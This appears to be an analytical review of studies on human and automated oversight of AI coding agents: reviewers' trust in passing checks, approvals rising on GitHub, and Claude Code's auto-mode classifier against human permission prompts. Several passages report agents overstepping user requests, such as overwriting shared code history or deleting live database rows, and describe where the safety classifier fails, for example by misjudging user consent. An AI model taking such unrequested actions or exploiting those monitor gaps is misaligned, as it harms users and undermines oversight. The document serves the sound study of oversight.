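| Extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant examined a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
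| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, participants did a further check after the code passed, but usually one that could not have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. A rule requiring reviewers to "do an additional check" would therefore have changed little.

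The five participants who had the evidence on their screens may not have deferred to the checks. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied this kind of error among engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When an automated aid misdiagnosed a fault, 11 students accepted the diagnosis. Five of the 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they saw. The fifth could report the contradictory reading but had followed the aid anyway.

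More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That makes sense if the hard part is working out what could be wrong with a billing function, which people learn by programming, not by delegating the work to agents.

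### Confident and wrong

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements, and they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, at 4.3 versus 4.1 in the first round and 4.2 versus 3.9 in the second. Seeing their first-round results did not make them noticeably better at judging whether a solution met the requirements.

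Tufano's reviewers were also about as confident when they had missed half the planted issues as when they had reported nearly all of them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Participants judged 74% of the correct AI-written assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations raised it to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation, and participants were less accurate with them than with good explanations. Reassuring text beside code can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate.

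Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they resolved the defect. A team might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer whether she checked a change as carefully as usual than by asking whether she is sure of it. But participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, when having just found a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

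Tasks in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer successful participants spent looking. Successful participants also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer who measured reviewers' attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily conclude that careful reviewers were idle.

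Developers describe their own habits more favourably. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what would be enough for them to approve a pull request. For AI-written pull requests, 55% chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 29% for human-written ones, and they said they relied less on test coverage. The billing task required this kind of reasoning. Dissanayake's participants visibly examined risks specific to the task in only 40 of 71 cases, although some may have reasoned silently. The survey respondents may also be more careful with code that matters to them than study participants are in a laboratory.

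### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure revives people's attention and that a single success can relax it again, though they call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

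Even that may be too generous. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. The two groups also had mostly different tasks, and only two of the six functions appeared in both. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but with so few cases that adjustment can't be precise. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Together the groups resolved 13 of 35 defects, but the paper gives the combined rate as 40%, which would be 14. If the missing defect belongs to the group of six, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

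A brief rise in attention doesn't explain the numbers very well either. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their attention had risen after the failure and then returned to normal, the last group should have resolved about 39% too, but it resolved only 1 of 11. Hard tasks or bad luck probably account for part of the drop. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks came in the second round, after participants had seen a visible failure in the first.

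Studies of other kinds of automation differ on how long people stay more careful after seeing it fail. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people could watch videos in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. They watched the road more when the car swerved into the next lane, but returned to their videos soon after it recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues found a much longer effect in the spacecraft simulation. Students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start went on to check 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen it fail, and the difference lasted through 20 correct diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

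These results may differ because participants saw different parts of the system fail. Reichenbach's students saw the aid itself make a mistake. In the programming experiment, participants saw the agent make a mistake and the checks catch it, which gave them reason to distrust the agent but also to trust the checks. They did not learn that the checks could miss something until they saw their results between rounds, and their performance then improved.

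An earlier spacecraft experiment also suggests that experiencing one kind of failure prepares people mainly for that kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned all their students that the diagnostic aid might fail, but only half of them saw it miss faults during training. When it later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen it happen. Seeing missed faults did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, a different kind of failure. When the aid missed another fault, after two correct alarms, just 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, apparently because they had now experienced a miss themselves.

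A reviewer may therefore need to see a safety label turn out to be wrong, not just see an agent write bad code, before she checks labelled changes more carefully. If so, faults planted to keep reviewers alert may need to carry safety labels. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how reviewers' attention changes over months.

### How much the pass message contributed

Everyone in Dissanayake's experiment saw the checks, so we cannot tell how many silent defects the same people would have found without them. They might have missed many anyway, since Kaufman's participants had no pass message and still misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions. The disclaimer did not prevent most of the misses in the first round, and we cannot tell whether it prevented some, because the experiment had no comparison group that never received it.

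Some participants did say that the pass convinced them their code was correct. One ran the test cases and the required checks and, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But the code had to pass before participants could hand over the function, so they may have taken a pass to mean that they were finished as much as that the code was safe. An advisory label doesn't necessarily imply that the work is finished.

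Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. Saving effort is sensible if the person knows the code may be wrong. But the confidence ratings suggest that most participants did not knowingly accept that risk, because they believed their faulty solutions met every requirement.

Half of the agent's functions that initially passed were wrong. That share is presumably far higher than in ordinary work, so it makes light checking look worse than it usually is. But when code does fail, it often fails silently. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested the checks that coding agents write into their own programs to report failures. In four of five settings, these checks missed at least half of the failures, and in one they missed 89%.

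Field data suggest that automated checks change what reviewers discuss, but don't show whether reviewers miss more defects. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers of test code discussed defects less after their projects adopted GitHub's tool for running checks automatically. The reviewers may have become less attentive, or the checks may have left them fewer defects to discuss.

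Tests can also improve people's judgement if they see what is being tested. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly when they looked at individual tests and decided whether each should pass. Dissanayake's participants saw only that hidden checks had passed, so they had nothing to compare with the requirements. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools make clear what a pass establishes and point out requirements that no test covers. If participants had seen a note that no test of the billing function included a refund, they would have known to check how it handled refunds.

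## Human reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub

The experiments with programmers were too short to show what happens to people who review agents' work for months. GitHub records who approved each pull request and what they wrote, and several research groups have searched such records for signs that reviewers are becoming less careful. The records don't show how closely anyone read the code or how many faults they missed. Some of the studies look only at the effects of repeated reviewing, and others follow projects that added automated reviews. None isolates the effect of a bare verdict like the online shop's "low risk" label.

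### Approvals rise with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a change within individual reviewers. They studied 11,429 reviews from popular projects over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later group and compared the two. A review on GitHub can approve the code, request changes or only comment.

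The average reviewer approved in 30.5% of their earlier reviews and 36.6% of their later ones. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest. The shift is modest but too consistent to be chance.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, average per reviewer | 30.5% | 36.6% | Each person's earlier and later reviews |
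| Approvals, all reviews pooled | 30.1% | 36.8% | Each person's earlier and later reviews |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth by experience |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth by experience |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Each person's earlier and later reviews |

Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise in approvals, of 14.5 percentage points, between the first tenth of reviews and the last. They pooled all the reviews and ordered them by their place in each reviewer's sequence (first review, second review and so on). Half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so the last four tenths must come entirely from the other half. The last tenth probably comes mostly from the 52 people who had done 50 or more. If frequent reviewers were more lenient from the start, approvals would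 rise across the tenths even if no reviewer became more lenient.

Comparing the first and last tenths also makes any trend look bigger than comparing the halves does. Even if every reviewer contributed equally to every tenth, a steady rise with a gap of 6.7 points between the halves would have a gap of about 12 points between the first and last tenths. The paired comparison better measures how much people changed.

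The halving of requests for changes needs the same caution. Yu and colleagues also report rates of 11.2% for the earlier half and 5.6% for the later half, but these are exactly the rates for the first and last tenths. Averaging the tenths within each half gives a smaller fall, from about 8.9% to 6.7%.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have a growing backlog, which delays their reviews and eventually leads them to approve. Or habituation may have made them inspect the code less. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but say they cannot exclude justified trust, because they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025.

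This gap matters because better code and worse reviewing can raise the approval rate by the same amount. Suppose 40 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault, and a reviewer catches half of those and approves everything else. She approves 80, including 20 faulty ones. A few months later, she approves 90 of every 100. If the agent has improved and only 20 are now faulty, she still catches half and approves 10 faulty ones. If 40 are still faulty, she now catches only a quarter and approves 30 faulty ones.

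The main argument for habituation is that reviewers' comments fell as their approvals rose. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect the code as deeply as before. That seems wrong, because it is sensible to inspect code less deeply when faults are rarer, and better code leaves less to comment on. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), but this is partly because a reviewer who approves usually has less to explain than one who objects.

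The approval rate also depends on how many rounds of review a pull request needs. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one of her three reviews is an approval. If the agent responds better to her first comment and she approves in the second round, her approval rate is one in two, though she has still accepted only one pull request. Some of the rise could therefore come from agents following instructions better or reviewers giving clearer ones.

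Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. The most useful test compared agents' pull requests with 6,618 that people wrote in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and human-written code in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. The gap was even wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written code.

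The comparison does not rule out the possibility that the agents improved. Developers may also have started giving routine work to agents and keeping the harder work for themselves, which would raise the approval rate for agents' pull requests and lower the rate for humans'. The typical size of agents' pull requests did not fall during the period, but a change of the same length can involve easier work or be better written. The comparison also uses monthly totals, because too few individual reviewers had enough data for a paired test.

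Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. For each reviewer, they estimated how approval varied with the number of reviews done and with the date, and found that the number of reviews mattered more. But both increase together for every reviewer, and 17 reviews is a very small sample for separating their effects.

When each agent is considered separately, only Copilot's reviewers became clearly more approving, by 9.1 points. The changes for three other coding agents, Devin, Codex and Cursor, could all be chance. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one agent's code. But the agents could all have improved over the same months.

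The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review more than tripled, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues conclude that pull requests waited longer and reviewers spent less time inspecting code, but they measured only the total time. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar slowdown in a separate sample, where the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. The median for human-written pull requests also rose, from about five hours to eight, which suggests that longer queues are at least part of the reason.

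The data show that people approved agents' code more often as they gained experience, but not that they let more faults through. They cover changes over months, not the loss of vigilance that can occur within one session of approving an agent's commands. Yu and colleagues did not record whether reviewers had seen an automated verdict, so the data provide no evidence about safety labels.

### Whether anyone reviews at all

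However, other records suggest that human review is becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that, across 2,860 public projects, over half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written pull requests. They contrast this with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both trends could be real. More projects may now have someone review each change, while the reviewers become quicker to approve.

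The projects that still skipped reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without a human review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This looks like a sensible way to save effort, since a bad test usually does less immediate harm than a bad fix, although a bad test can let later faults through.

Whether these reviews are independent depends on whether the agent or the developer who started it counts as the code's author. In the average project, that developer was the only person involved in reviewing 40% of the agents' pull requests. Such a review is independent if the agent is the author, but if the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues show that this choice determines whether independent review is more common for agents' code or for human-written code.

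Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 open-source projects from organisations that develop AI in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Reviewers were typically about eight percentage points less likely to review a pull request with traceable AI use than one without. But this figure gives the most weight to projects with the most pull requests, and the gap disappeared when they weighted projects by number of core contributors instead. In June 2026, for example, the review rates for pull requests with and without traceable AI use were 71.2% and 78.8% on the first method, and 78.1% and 78.2% on the second. A small number of busy projects with low review rates therefore seem to account for the gap, and it is not evidence that reviewers in general neglect AI-written code.

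Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026 for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 1.44 for those with it. They regard this as a sign of reduced attention. But the pull requests had also become much longer. Comments per reviewed pull request, calculated from their figures, fell much less, from about 1.45 to 1.1, and the June figure was the same with or without detected AI use. Reviewers may well be spreading their attention more thinly, since longer changes take more reading. But because the fall was similar for both kinds of code, it gives little support to the idea that reviewers have become habituated to agents in particular, though some of the code without detected AI use probably came from AI too.

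### Comments that instruct the agent

Counting human comments can also overstate how much checking people do, because some comments only tell an agent what to do next. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used the same public dataset as Yu and colleagues to compare 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by humans from the same projects. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

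What they wrote was different. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into instructions to an AI agent, commands to other automated tools, and everything else, which they called human review:

| Type of human comment | On agents' pull requests | On human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 65.5% | 93.6% |
| Instruction to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Command or message about other automation | 8.6% | 4.8% |

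The share of comments that evaluate the code is probably even lower than 65.5%, because the "human review" category includes remarks such as "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). However, some instructions depend on careful reading. If the shop's reviewer noticed the loosened check and wrote "Copilot, fix the permission test", Duma and colleagues would count her comment as an instruction, although she had found the kind of fault that review is meant to catch.

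The counts from Duma and colleagues work out to 0.43 human review comments per agent's pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. Counting instructions to agents as review raises the figures to 0.60 and 0.75, so excluding those instructions explains over half of the gap. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They also treated pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read them carefully and approved them without commenting.

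Automated reviewers wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests, so many of the reviewers in the *Habituation at the Gate* dataset could probably see an automated review. If such reviews became more common or more reassuring during 2025, they could have contributed to the rise in approvals. Neither study compares the same reviewers with and without automated reviews.

### Projects that added an automated reviewer

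*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It compares 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which opened to public testing in February 2025, with 1,902 who did not. Copilot comments on specific lines, summarises its findings and suggests revisions, so the study is about automated reviews rather than bare safety verdicts.

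After the adoption of Copilot, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments per pull request. These increases suggest that maintainers did not simply leave the reviewing to Copilot. But the comment count may include Copilot's own comments, in which case the number of human comments could have stayed the same or fallen.

The effect of Copilot's review on merging speed depended on who had opened the pull request. At any given moment, projects were about 4% more likely to merge a person's open pull request if Copilot had reviewed it, but about 21% less likely to merge one from an automated account if Copilot had reviewed it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer speeds up work on human contributions but not on automated ones.

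The second result is hard to attribute to Copilot because Xu and colleagues compared both groups with all the pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, and people wrote most of those. Projects may merge automated contributions more slowly, whoever reviews them. The result is also weak evidence about AI agents, which accounted for only 1.7% of the pull requests. Most of the automated accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a project's software libraries.

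Human-written changes may have merged faster because reviewers relied on Copilot, or because authors fixed the problems it found before anyone else pointed them out. In a separate analysis that accounted for size, the advantage was larger for a change of average size, at about 16%, and shrank as changes grew longer. Xu and colleagues suggest that large changes still need human judgement. They did not measure missed faults, so the faster merging could have made the projects safer or less safe.

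*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI, and it included a rough measure of what happened after approval. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

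Workload seems to explain these figures better than habituation does, although they look like evidence of complacency. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes she approved without comment roughly doubled. If habituation were the main cause, the number of reviews with comments would probably have fallen too. Instead, reviewers seem to have divided a fixed amount of attention among more changes. The figures do not show whether they gave that attention to the right changes.

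He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those marked as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both figures should have risen if lighter review had let through many more obvious faults, so they give some support to the view that the company was right to review less closely. But a team undoes a change only after someone notices the problem. The shop's loosened check would not slow the page down or produce an error message, so it could stay in place for months without affecting either figure. He and colleagues therefore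 claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

The company's records also cannot show how the automated reviews affected the people who saw them, because the agents improved, the workload grew and automated reviews spread during the same months. Towards the end, the company also began approving some changes automatically. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' thinking, including automation bias and fatigue. To isolate a label's effect, a field study would need to choose at random which reviewers see it.

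### Asking people to explain the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring people's understanding directly through "comprehension audits". They designed these for leading AI companies, where AI already writes most of the code, but the idea could apply to any important software. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice. Without using AI, those people must explain how the work functions, why they built it that way and how it can fail. Someone in the group must be able to explain each important aspect, but nobody has to explain AI model behavior that the whole field does not understand.

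If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the group's members can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the department would lose its permission to release software. The audits would cover only a random sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

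The people who accepted the shop's pull request would have to explain what all four files do, including the check on who may open an order. A reviewer who approved it after reading "low risk" would probably struggle to do so, even if her approval looked normal in the project's records. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical team that has reviewed every pull request on time but does not know that its program gives partial scores to unfinished experiments.

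Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to check more carefully if they know they might be audited, and cite research on pilots by Mosier and colleagues, but the accountability demands in that research had no significant effect. An audit with real consequences may work better than an experimenter's instructions, but this is untested. A reviewer can also understand a change well enough to explain it and still miss a bug, or reasonably accept a trivial change without being able to explain every line.

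## Permission prompts and automatic approval in Claude Code

A reviewer on GitHub sees a pull request after the agent has finished writing it, but the person running the agent may have to decide on dozens of commands while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to stop by default before most actions that edited files, ran commands or reached the network, and wait for the user to approve or refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, an automated gate, the default. Anthropic defended the change partly with an experiment in which people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while the gate stopped nearly nine in ten.

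### What auto mode checks

In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, such as one that requires a prompt before any code upload. It then allows most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder other than a few protected ones. Everything else, mainly commands and network operations, goes to the classifier.

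The classifier checks for known kinds of dangerous action and for actions that go beyond what the user asked for. By default, it blocks actions such as mass-deleting files in cloud storage and releasing new code to a live service. It also stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so auto mode leaves code review to people, whereas Meta has a system that merges some changes automatically.

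The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When the company tried including the explanations and the output of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. Human reviewers, however, usually read the agent's explanations first, and in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, inaccurate explanations made programmers more confident.

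When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The classifier would not have caught the online shop's loosened check, because the agent made that change by editing a file in the project folder, and such edits don't go to the classifier. Someone would still have to find the fault in the pull request.

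Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Zac Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it to work other than programming. Anthropic had already turned it on by default in Claude Science, which also runs code for its users (Anthropic, 2026). A later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283.

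### Approvals in everyday use

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex but review plans more carefully.

The 97% approval rate can't show this on its own. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The rejection rates for plans and commands also measure different things. A user who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change, so a rejection is often a way of improving the plan. A command is usually a small step towards something the user has already agreed to, so she would reject commands less often than plans even if she read both with equal care.

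Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down, since people who turn prompts off presumably find them a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts turned off.

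For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all. In March, Anthropic said it had built auto mode for people who were skipping the prompts and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command carefully.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study to measure how often people stop a dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

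The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
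| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People therefore caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If Claude Code had stopped every command that either people or the classifier objected to, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers did better on the commands that the classifier also stopped, catching 15% of them. At that rate they would have caught 17 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, instead of six, so those commands seem to have been harder for people too. Strigini and colleagues warned about this shared difficulty in breast screening. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if it used only a few, a single subtle one could account for much of the gap.

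The table also shows the most harm a safety label could have done if Claude Code had shown these testers the classifier's verdict as advice. False "safe" labels could have made them miss at most six more dangerous commands, because they caught only six of the mislabeled commands without the advice. Even then, the advice would have raised the total if they had stopped more than 143 of the 937 commands it correctly called dangerous. But they would have had to heed nearly every warning to match the gate.

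A label can do little further damage where people are barely checking, but it is a greater risk for a careful reviewer. Someone who would have caught half of the 116 commands unaided could miss up to 58 more by trusting the label.

### How much is approval fatigue?

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with habituation within a single session, which the GitHub records could not show. The 5% rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

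However, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had performed as well as they did, the overall rejection rate for dangerous commands would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%.

The decline may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that had seen 50 or more may have had a higher share of careless people from the start.

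### How far the experiment carries

The testers saw no safety label, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label makes people look less carefully. It measures what people catch unaided, which is the baseline for judging any label.

That starting point may be too low. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and someone who knows she is in a test environment may reasonably think a destructive command will do no harm. Their skills also matter, because someone who can't read a command won't recognise a dangerous one, however attentive she is. Anthropic describes the testers as professional testers in its text but as developers in its chart.

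The clearly dangerous commands that researchers inserted were also of a kind that the classifier handles well. It is weaker when the danger depends on what the user meant. In March Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant, but the inserted commands did not test that advantage.

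The catch rate also has to be weighed against false alarms, because a gate that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Its first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. The second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. This raised the misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for removing most of the false alarms.

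The company has a commercial interest in that choice. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks and found that it stopped most of them.

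These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result for people who click through prompts as the testers did, since those people would need to be more than six times as good to match the classifier. But the weaknesses do make it unclear how the classifier compares with a developer who is protecting her own company's data and reads each command.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

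The two groups are hard to compare because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's guide recommends manual approval for sensitive work. If users followed that advice, the agent had more opportunities to damage something important in manual sessions, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and ten in each involved serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the rate across all sessions, flagged and unflagged, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

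### Reviewing the important actions oneself

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Some Anthropic customers already do this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each action by hand. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

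The advice seems to conflict with an experiment in which testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The advice still makes sense if people check a few important actions far more carefully than the testers checked a long series of routine ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it.

In manual mode, Claude Code's classifier does not review commands. In auto mode, a user can write a rule that requires a prompt for certain actions, but Claude Code applies that rule first, so matching actions go to her instead of the classifier. In both cases her judgement replaces the classifier's. If she is no more careful than the testers, a check that catches 14% of dangerous commands replaces one that catches 89%. Claude Code could avoid this by running the classifier first and then asking her about the important actions it had allowed.

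### Rules written in advance

Users might also decide what to allow before the agent starts, when nothing is interrupting them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

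Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked | Overstepping actions approved when asked |
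|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The participants who wrote rules had the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

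It is unclear why they said yes more often than the other groups. Anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt for that kind of action, so the people who did see prompts may have been the more permissive ones. But the share blocked was still the lowest of the three groups, even though it includes everything a "never" rule stopped. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the participants from the original random draw.

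Approving an overstepping action was not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. However, participants in the third group also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

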